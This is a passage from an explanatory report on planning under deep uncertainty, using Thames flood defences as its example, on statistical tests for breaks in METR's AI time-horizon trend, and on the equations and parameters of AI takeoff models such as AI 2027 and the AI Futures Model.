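| Repair existing defences | 2 (0) | 8 (0) | 40 (25) | 25 | 6.0 |
| Raise walls, reserve land, build a barrier if needed | 5 (3) | 9 (1) | 18 (3) | 3 | 7.1 |
| Build a large barrier now | 14 (12) | 14 (6) | 15 (0) | 12 | 14.1 |

The minimax regret rule selects the staged strategy, which is not the cheapest in any of the three futures but never costs more than £3 billion above the cheapest. Someone who trusts the probabilities and wants the lowest expected cost would repair the existing defences, saving about £1 billion on average and accepting a 5% chance of a very expensive mistake.

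The choice depends on how likely a high rise is. If the probability of a medium rise stays at 35%, the staged strategy has the lowest expected cost when the probability of a high rise is between about 9% and 63%. Above that range, building now is cheapest. Two experts who put the probability of a high rise at 15% and 50% disagree a great deal, but both should recommend the staged strategy. Lempert and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis, in which planners work out what they would have to believe to prefer one option over another.

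The real calculation for the Thames gave a similar result. When the planners replaced the central scenario with the worst case, the ranking of the long-term options changed, but the decisions they had to make immediately stayed the same.

### Objections

One objection is that the analysts' choice of futures can determine the result. Suppose somebody adds a future with extreme sea-level rise to the example, in which the three strategies cost £100 billion, £60 billion and £30 billion. The staged strategy's largest regret rises to £30 billion, so the rule favours building a barrier now, which has a largest regret of £12 billion, even though nobody has learned anything new about the sea. The minimax regret rule is especially vulnerable to this because it gives an extremely unlikely future as much weight as a likely one.

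Supporters of these methods can reply that anyone who relies on a single forecast is also choosing a future, usually less visibly. In 2007, when the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. They assumed that without the guarantee, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured victims of a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors and found that the guarantee saved money under almost any other assumption about compensation. This is a good reply to someone who prefers a single forecast, but it doesn't help much with the extreme sea-level rise, where planners still have to judge whether a future is plausible enough to include.

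Flexibility also costs money. In the example, the staged strategy wastes £3 billion if the sea rises only a little. On the Thames, the Environment Agency will have to secure land for options it never uses. Its *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan at about £16.2 billion between 2023 and 2100, around 50% more than in 2012, though it attributes the increase partly to inflation and to walls deteriorating faster than expected. Paying to keep options open makes sense only if planners will learn something useful before they have to choose and can still finish the work in time. Both conditions seemed to hold on the Thames in 2012, when the barrier was expected to last almost 60 more years.

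The second condition now looks less secure. In August 2026, Greenwich Wire (2026) reported, citing the *Financial Times*, that senior Agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates were closing more often than expected. IET, the engineering institution, cited a cost estimate of at least £20 billion from the same report. If a replacement takes 30 years, as the official deadlines of 2040 for the decision and 2070 for the replacement imply, the decision was due between 2020 and 2030. The trigger was designed to prevent a late decision, but the 2040 deadline may be up to 20 years too late.

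In PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, the hydrologist Hannah Cloke says she would be more comfortable with a decision before 2040, noting that the first barrier arrived 31 years after the 1953 flood. She considers the barrier's 50 closures in 2013–14 a wake-up call. But only two other years up to 2020 had more than ten closures, and the Environment Agency found no statistically significant increase over the barrier's first four decades. One bad winter is poor evidence of a trend, but waiting until closures averaged 50 a year would leave no time to raise the walls.

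Planners can reduce this risk by watching several indicators, including ones that change early, and by adding a safety margin to the lead time. They can also keep a temporary measure ready, such as rotating the barrier's gates further. A wider margin means more false alarms, so they have to weigh the risk of acting too early against the risk of acting too late. Early-warning signals for the Atlantic circulation involve a similar trade-off.

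Finally, planners who try to avoid probabilities tend to end up using them without saying so. The Thames planners couldn't assign a probability to each sea level in 2100, but they still had to decide that 2.7 m was a plausible worst case and 4.2 m was not. Two of the plan's thresholds are levels with a 0.1% chance of occurring in a year, which statisticians have to estimate from tide records. When the Agency lowered its estimate of the present 1-in-1,000 storm tide, that change alone suggested a later deadline for the downstream walls.

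The best reply is to admit this and introduce the probabilities openly at the end. Planners can first find the conditions under which each strategy fails, then ask how likely those conditions would have to be to change the decision. In the example, they need only judge whether the probability of a high rise is above or below about 9%. This is still a judgement about probability, but it is easier than producing a full forecast, and people can see how it affects the decision.

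### Faster change and AI

Lempert (2025) has since argued, in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, that this way of planning suits a society changing quickly in many respects at once. He starts from 75 years of unprecedented growth in human activity and its effects on the planet, and thinks some kind of transformation of society is now inevitable and sure to surprise experts and decision-makers. When it does, advice that relies on predictions can lose the public's trust. He recommends using several models, learning as events unfold, and developing plans with the people they affect.

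Attempts to apply these methods to AI policy are at an early stage. AI companies and legislators have adopted one part, the trigger. For example, Anthropic has a threshold for faster AI progress, and some laws apply above a certain amount of computing power. But no government seems to have an AI plan like the Thames plan, which sets out alternative pathways, the conditions each can handle and a lead time for every measure.

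The AI Futures Project already runs its takeoff model many times with different assumptions, but mainly to estimate when AI will reach certain milestones. An analyst using Robust Decision Making would add proposed policies to each run, such as a pause or a requirement to report to regulators, and look for the conditions in which each one fails. The results would still depend on whether the model represents takeoff properly. The Thames planners had a good understanding of how water gets over a flood wall, but there are no past takeoffs to check a takeoff model against.

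Fast change makes triggers much harder to set. Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles every three months, roughly the recent pace of METR's time horizon, and a safeguard takes a year to put in place. The measure doubles four times in that year, so the trigger has to be set at one-sixteenth of the dangerous level. The danger may look remote then, and many people will think the trigger is a false alarm. If the measure then starts doubling every two months, it reaches the dangerous level after eight months and is at four times that level when the safeguard is ready. In the earlier example of a new barrier, underestimating the speed by the same proportion left the water 15 cm above its threshold.

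Reviews would also have to be far more frequent than the Thames plan's, which are five years apart. In five years, a measure that doubles every three months would double 20 times, about a millionfold increase. That pace would leave little time to learn between a trigger and the action it starts, though learning is the main reason for keeping options open. AI companies also hold much of the evidence about their own progress and can speed it up or slow it down, whereas anyone can check a tide gauge and the sea does not respond to the plan.

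Governments could still shorten the lead time by preparing measures in advance, as Chan and colleagues recommend. Building the Thames Barrier took decades, but now that it exists, the Agency can close it whenever it forecasts a dangerous tide. The equivalent for AI would be a trigger that activates powers a government already has, with staff who have practised using them.

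## METR's time-horizon trend and the test for a change in the pace of AI progress

AI ability cannot be measured directly, as the Environment Agency measures the height of the Thames with a gauge. METR instead estimates it from how models perform on a set of tasks, and forecasters fit a trend to the estimates. That trend is now about twice as steep as the one METR published in March 2025. Forecasters need months of data to recognise such a change, and METR's estimates become less reliable as AI models improve.

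### From tasks to a trend line

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them the same instructions as the AI models, and times them on each task. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, because these people are new to each task, a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours, while someone who already knew the project might be faster.

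METR then runs each AI model several times on every task, scores the results automatically, and fits a curve that relates success to task length:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The model succeeds 80% of the time at a shorter length, h × (1/4)^(1/β). METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% success but only about 70 minutes at 80%.

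The 12 hours are human working time. AI models are usually much faster on the tasks they can do. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of similar length. On tasks near its time horizon of just over two hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each time horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR does not use the release dates to estimate the time horizons themselves. METR therefore found exponential growth in the data rather than building it into the method.

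### From 7 months to 3.6

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The revised trend still uses the original estimates for models from before 2023. The doubling times below show the effect of the revision.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
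| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time depends heavily on the first year included, which suggests that the trend became steeper at some point. It also depends on the tasks. When METR switched to a new set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The new trend line was steeper than the old one, even though METR based both on mostly the same models.

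In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is about half the original estimate of 7 months, but longer than the 89 days METR had found in January for models since 2024. The drop from 7 months is probably due to a change that began around 2024, not to a new acceleration in 2026.

### Testing for a break that has already begun

Unlike the early-warning signals for the Atlantic circulation, most statistical tests for structural breaks look for a change that has already begun.

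The economist Gregory Chow published the classic test in 1960. Suppose a forecaster suspects that the trend changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a kind of model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The forecaster fits one line to all the data, then separate lines to the models before and after that date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

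F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the separate lines. Each line has k parameters, here a slope and an intercept, and n is the number of AI models. If n = 20, S = 6 and S₁ + S₂ = 4, then F = 4.0. If the trend had not changed, F would exceed about 3.6 only 5% of the time, so the forecaster would conclude that it had changed.

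This holds only if the forecaster chose the date without looking at the data. Someone who tries every date and keeps the best one will often find a break in a series that has none. In a standard case with two parameters, correcting for this search roughly doubles the threshold, so 4.0 is no longer enough.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates. For each number of breaks, their method finds the way of dividing the series into segments that gives the smallest total error. It adds another break only if the fit improves enough. Each segment must have a minimum length, commonly 15% of the series, which is three AI models in a series of 20. The method therefore can't find a break that only the latest one or two models reflect.

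*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted eight kinds of curve to METR's time horizons and three other measures, then compared how well each curve predicted later data. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit on those three was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. A single line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML, a machine-learning test that gives AI models five attempts and no outside tools. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

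Several accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact rate of growth. The pair of lines implies steady exponential growth from now on, while some of the other curves keep getting steeper. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* likewise reports that four statistical models fit METR's results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

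### How long a break takes to notice

These tests work best with plenty of data from after the break, but a forecaster following the trend as it happens has results from only a few new models.

If the doubling time suddenly fell from 7 months to 3.6, time horizons would pull away from the old line by 1/3.6 − 1/7 = 0.135 doublings a month. METR's 95% error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction (METR, January 2026), which corresponds to a standard deviation of half a doubling. If individual estimates scatter around the line by that much, a new model would be two standard deviations above the old line once the gap reached a full doubling. That would take 1/0.135 = 7.4 months, in which time horizons would double about twice.

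The table follows a model released every two months, each exactly on the new line.

| Months since break | Doublings so far | Doublings on old line | Gap in standard deviations | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 5.6 |

The last column uses CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page devised in 1954 for factory quality control. After each new model, the forecaster takes the gap in standard deviations, subtracts an allowance (here 0.5), and adds the result to a running total, which resets to zero whenever it would become negative. A run of moderate errors in the same direction can therefore raise an alarm even if no single error is large.

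With its alarm threshold set at 3, CUSUM detects the break at month 8, no sooner than a forecaster who waits for a single model to be two standard deviations above the trend line. But if the trend had not changed, CUSUM would raise a false alarm only about every 120 models, compared with every 44 for the single-model rule. A lower threshold would detect the break earlier but raise more false alarms.

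Bayesian changepoint detection gives a probability that the trend has broken, instead of an alarm. In the version that Ryan Adams and David MacKay published in 2007, the forecaster keeps a probability for each possible time since the last break and updates them all when new data arrive. In a simple example, a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the trend broke 7.4 months ago, and then a new model appears exactly on the faster trend line. That result is about 7.4 times as likely if the trend broke than if it didn't, so the probability of a break rises to 45%. A second, equally strong result would raise it to 86%.

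These calculations assume that the forecaster knows the old trend line exactly and that errors in different models' measured time horizons are independent. METR tests every model on largely the same tasks, so several models in a row may look too good for the same reason.

The real change was also hard to recognise at the time. In August 2025, eleven months after the first reasoning model, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much.

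### Allowing for breaks that have not happened yet

A forecaster who has confirmed a break usually extends the new line, which assumes that there will be no more breaks. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, a 2006 paper by the economists Hashem Pesaran, Davide Pettenuzzo and Allan Timmermann, drops this assumption. It treats the parameters of each regime as draws from a common distribution, which the forecaster estimates from the regimes so far. The lengths of past regimes likewise indicate how often breaks happen. The forecast averages over the possible numbers of future breaks:

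P(future value) = sum over j of P(j more breaks) × P(future value | j more breaks)

The forecast keeps the current parameters until there is another break, then uses new ones from the common distribution. The three economists tested the method on US Treasury bill rates, where it forecast better than a range of alternatives.

The extra uncertainty grows with the length of the forecast. If the chance of a break is 3% a month, the chance of at least one is 9% over three months and 52% over two years.

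For example, a forecaster might start with a time horizon of 24 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, and give a 50% chance that the doubling time changes once, after one year. If it changes, it is equally likely to become 7 months or 1.8 months.

| Case | Probability | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Break to slower growth | 25% | 800 hours |
| No break | 50% | 2,400 hours |
| Break to faster growth | 25% | 24,600 hours |

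Without breaks, the standard deviation in this example would be half a doubling, all of it from scatter. The possible break raises it to nearly two doublings, but would hardly change the forecast for three months ahead.

METR's series has one clear past break, so the forecaster has to estimate the spread of possible future growth rates mostly by judgement. A longer series would help only if the next break resembled earlier ones, and a break caused by AI taking over AI research might not.

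### The measurements get worse as the trend continues

METR's test has mostly short tasks, so it is less precise for models that can do long ones. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours.

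That interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. If every new model's estimate were this uncertain, a forecaster would need over 13 months to see a single model two standard deviations above the old line. Time horizons would have doubled nearly four times by then.

In March 2026, a research note by METR (2026) showed how much the estimate for Opus 4.6 depended on choices in the analysis:

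| Change to the analysis | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that METR has published | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Surprisingly, better results on easy tasks lower the time horizon. Occasional failures on those tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Adding more very long tasks would reduce this effect, because their results would constrain the far end of the curve.

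The correction for task lengths is the least certain of the three. METR found that 80% of its estimated lengths were within a factor of four of the true value. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be too high, which makes the best AI models look better than they are.

An error in METR's estimates of task length would change the doubling time if it affected only the long tasks, but not if it applied equally to all tasks. METR researcher Tom Cunningham had pointed out this possibility, and METR's January note mentions it. A doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings in a year. If METR had overestimated the length of the long tasks by a factor of two, one of those doublings would be an error, and the real doubling time would be about 5 months.

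Nguyen and Fithian found another problem with using human time as a scale. On METR's tasks, difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The best models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the measured acceleration may come from the scale. This effect can't explain fast growth after models had passed 30 minutes.

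By early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning few tasks were still too hard for the best models. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, relying partly on information from Anthropic. Without an upper limit, the test results could not have ruled out a faster trend.

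Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work to time two people on each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours, even if every attempt succeeded.

### Cotra's forecast and the November tasks

A forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made on 14 January 2026 shows how hard it was to follow the trend through this period. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon then, about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up. She gave an 80% chance of a figure above 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above 40.

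Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours in February. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally and was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

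The best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours on the new tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November. That is close to Cotra's original median and well below her revised guess. But the new tasks are harder, so this figure may not be comparable with the 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Calculating a doubling time from the two figures would give nearly eight months, more than twice METR's own estimate. The January forecast may have been better than it looked in March, but the change of tasks makes it impossible to score properly.

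Cotra also doubts that time horizons mean much for projects lasting months. A person debugging a program for an hour has to keep all the details in mind, so the work would be hard to share. But a project of several months usually consists of shorter tasks that different people can do. If AI models could reliably complete 80-hour tasks and divide up larger projects among themselves, a project's length might hardly matter. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

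METR's November update also tested AI models on work that depends on judgement. In one test, the models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's staff graded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another test, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

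Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Grades like "borderline" show that models are improving, but a forecaster can't calculate a doubling time from them. Forecasters can therefore measure trends most precisely on software tasks with clear answers, while AI research also requires deciding which experiments are worth doing.

### Is the slope right even if the time horizons are wrong?

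METR's researchers have long argued that the doubling time is more reliable than any single time horizon. A November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports them. It allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons changed far more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

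Counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some people fail probably takes longer than the times of successful attempts indicate. METR had explained in January that it left out failures because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. METR's own correction for errors in the task lengths lowers the horizons, so it isn't clear whether the published figures are too high or too low.

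The reanalysis could not rule out one error in the slope. If METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, those people's fast times would make the tasks look shorter than they are, and the error would grow as AI models improved. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

METR has also found exponential growth in other fields, though at different levels. A critic commenting at Transformer, a publication about AI, called this weak confirmation because many of the other tests also rely on guessed task lengths and unrealistic tasks, and AI companies train their models to do well on them. The tests could agree because they share errors.

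### Naam's comparison with real work

The writer Ramez Naam makes a more fundamental criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI's performance on their own employees' research tasks. He calculates that, for the same AI models at 80% success, METR-style time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

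He gets larger ratios, 133 and 177, when he compares with the best models available on 1 September. He puts METR's trend at 26.7 hours on that date, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts.

Naam reconstructed the time horizons in these comparisons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR did not measure them. His 26.7 hours is for 80% success, but METR's highest estimate in November was 27 hours for 50% success. If the success curve were as flat as the one for Opus 4.6, that estimate would imply an 80% horizon of only about 2.6 hours, or 13 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This check is rough because METR's November tasks are harder than its old ones, but much of the 133-fold gap may come from the reconstruction.

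Naam lists three criticisms he has received. The first is about his use of the Epoch index. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare the same models. The third is that some of the employees' tasks may be impossible.

Impossible tasks could greatly shorten a time horizon measured at 80% success. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve for Opus 4.6, that would cut the measured time horizon to about a third. If 17.5% were impossible, the horizon would fall to a thirty-third of its original length, enough to explain the whole gap with OpenAI. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and METR's curve is least reliable at such high success rates. The calculation mainly shows that time horizons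 at 80% are a fragile way to compare two sets of tasks.

METR never presented its time horizons as a measure of ordinary work. Its documentation notes that AI models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks one part of it. On tasks that involve using a computer by sight, METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. A large gap between its tests and real research is therefore unsurprising, and Naam is right that forecasters should not ignore it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar gap at Epoch AI, where none of six AI models met the standard for an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's own index.

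A constant gap would delay the date when AI can do real research but would not change the doubling time. Slow growth at OpenAI, which Naam claims, would count more against the trend, but the claim covers only about four months. Over that period, doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months would produce results about half a doubling apart. That difference is one standard deviation of noise like METR's, too little to tell the two apart. Another year of data from OpenAI and Google would be much better evidence.

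### What follows from a faster trend

A forecaster who accepts the faster trend should use it for the next few months. At the new pace, a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 would reach 167 hours, or one working month, in about September 2027, compared with mid-2028 at the old pace. Both dates are earlier than the one METR calculated in 2025, because time horizons have already risen well above the old trend line. These dates apply to software tasks with checkable answers, and AI could take considerably longer to reach the same time horizon on research that depends on judgement.

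A series that doubles every 3.6 months is still exponential, so the faster trend doesn't show that the growth rate will keep rising. If AI were improving AI in a strengthening feedback loop, the doubling time should keep getting shorter. A forecaster would therefore look for further breaks in the trend after the first.

A break test also doesn't identify the cause of a change in pace. After METR's study of Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up research there, a post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offered a different explanation. On the Epoch index, OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company sped up only once. Each might have sped up when it began large-scale training of reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. AI agents in 2024 were not yet good enough to explain OpenAI's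 acceleration.

A similar dispute concerns OpenAI's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. METR reported an acceleration there in 2026. *gw's Shortform* (2026) attributes it to two years of ordinary human research that OpenAI applied all at once after solving problems with larger training runs.

Davidson argues that even sceptics should learn something from the acceleration. If AI did much of the extra research, it is already a more useful researcher than he had thought. If it didn't, the same research effort must be producing more progress than expected, which would also strengthen a future feedback loop.

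Comparing companies is one way to separate the explanations. If AI agents caused the acceleration, companies with similar agents should speed up at about the same time. If a new training method caused it, each company should speed up when it adopts the method. OpenAI and Anthropic sped up about a year apart, which fits the second explanation better. But two companies are a small sample, and Anthropic's acceleration came when agents had become good enough to help.

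## The AI 2027 and AI Futures models of AI takeoff

A break in METR's trend shows that the pace of AI progress has changed, but not why it changed or whether it will change again. Models of AI takeoff are meant to answer both questions by simulating the research that produces progress. They have equations for research done by humans and for research done by AI, and they calculate the date of the switch. A takeoff model therefore includes its own successor model, the equations that apply after the switch, but those equations need parameters for a regime that nobody has observed.

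### The research feedback equation

Economists who study growth often assume that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Takeoff models usually apply this assumption to AI software. If S is the quality of a company's software, meaning how much ability it gets from a given amount of computing power, and E is its research effort, then

(dS/dt)/S = cE^λ/S^β

The left-hand side is the growth rate of S. On the right, λ measures how much progress speeds up with extra effort, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. The ratio r = λ/β is roughly the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

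While humans do the research, E depends on hiring and budgets, not on S. If effort grows at a steady rate n, software growth becomes exponential whatever the value of r, and its rate settles at r × n, where the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty. With r = 1.2 and effort doubling every year, software doubles 1.2 times a year.

Once AI does the research, better software also means more effort, because a company can run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same computers. In the simplest case E is proportional to S, which gives

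(dS/dt)/S = kS^(λ − β)

where k is another constant. If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and the growth rate rises as software improves. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In the table below, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes four months.

| r | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
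| 1.2 | 0.5 | 7% shorter | 30 months |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | Same length | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 11% longer | 67 months |

In the top row, the equation's solution reaches infinity after five years, a finite-time singularity like the one in the 1960 population equation. In the bottom row, growth slows, but software still improves a thousandfold in five and a half years.

Effort also includes experiments, which need computing power. Suppose E = L^a × C^(1 − a), where L is research labour, C is computing power for experiments and a is 0.5. If C is fixed, four times as much labour only doubles the effort, and r has to be above 2 for growth to accelerate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* identifies two main obstacles to such an explosion, which are limited computing power for experiments and the months it could take to train each new generation of AI.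 It argues that both would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. In the equation, C would then grow with S even if the company bought no more computers.

### Davidson's 2023 model and GATE

Tom Davidson's 2023 model was an early attempt to build the feedback loop into a full forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost everything people can. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI in the model speeds up its own progress through impressive demonstrations, which persuade investors to pay for larger training runs, and by doing some of the research itself. After the model's "wakeup time", everyone realises that AI is important and much more money becomes available.

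Davidson divided research into many tasks and estimated how much more computing power AI would need to do all of them than to do the easiest fifth. As AI takes over tasks, research speeds up, so AI can do the remaining tasks sooner. The regime change is therefore gradual. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that adding this feedback to an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

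Epoch AI's GATE model uses a similar method to simulate AI investment, automation and economic growth together. With its median parameters, it predicts AGI in 2034. Neither model's creators said it was good at describing what happens after AI takes over all the research.

### AI 2027 and its infinite curve

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month story about an imaginary company called OpenBrain. During 2027, OpenBrain automates its coding, then its research, and builds superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything. The story presents 2027 as the most likely single year, but authors Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had later medians for AGI, 2028 and 2031 respectively, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

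A timeline model published with the story forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as a company would be with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length a superhuman coder would need. The time horizon grew exponentially in some simulations, while in others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, even without any help from AI research. With the other parameters at their medians, the superhuman coder arrived in September 2028 if growth was exponential and in January 2027 if the doublings sped up.

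The pseudonymous writer titotal objected that the accelerating curve reaches infinity by construction. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. The result then hardly depends on how good AI is at the start, so the forecast makes little use of METR's data. The curve reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in 34 months from a time horizon of one hour, and in about 41 months from one minute. With exponential growth, the same difference in starting point would delay the date by 30 months instead of seven.

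The authors defended the accelerating curve. They expected AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite. They also thought later doublings might be easier, because a two-year project may need few skills beyond those a one-year project needs.

This is a reasonable argument for an infinity at some date, but it does not show that each doubling should take 10% less time. At 5%, the curve in the example would reach infinity after 100 months instead of 50. The data then available could not distinguish the two figures, so titotal was right that the acceleration came mostly from the authors' judgement. But an exponential was also an assumption, and METR's measured doubling time later got shorter.

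The authors corrected their model in July 2025, and Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections. They later found that the timeline model had made the dates too early by assuming that software progress did not get harder, which amounts to setting β to zero. Under that assumption, if AI doubled the speed of research, it would permanently double the growth rate of software. The model also had a bug in how it calculated AI's contribution to research before the superhuman coder arrived.

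### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published a replacement, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It has three stages, which use the same formulas throughout:

- **Automating coding.** This stage ends with Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. This stage ends with SAR, when AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher.
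- **The intelligence explosion.** AI now does all the research, and the model simulates how quickly it improves. One later milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the last stage, progress can accelerate without more computing power if better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the previous one. This condition is much the same as r being above 1. In AI 2027's takeoff model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case with Lifland's parameters, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before, although doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. Progress could still be rapid in the other simulations, because the new model also lets computing power grow.

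The authors said that data supported only some of the parameters and that the rest were intuitive guesses. Several combine the two:

| Parameter | Data | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and staff | Past growth | Future growth |
| METR's time horizon | Measurements of released models | Which years to fit, and whether growth accelerates |
| Time horizon needed for Automated Coder | None | All of it |
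| AI's effect on coding speed | Employee surveys and a few experiments | How far to correct the surveys |
| Value of a top researcher's taste | Limited studies | Lifland's median was 3.7 times the value of a typical researcher's |
| How fast AI's taste improves | AI's past progress on other skills, later direct tests | Whether these carry over to research |

The parameters that matter most after the regime change are mostly the ones with the weakest data. Researchers can observe how quickly computing power has grown, but no company has yet had a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) whose progress it could measure.

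With median parameters, the new model predicted a superhuman coder at the end of 2031, almost five years later than the accelerating version of the old model. About two of those years came from giving AI less effect on research before it could do all the coding. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and the authors' other estimates each added about a year. Almost all of the difference came from changes to the model rather than new evidence about AI.

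### How the dates moved during 2026

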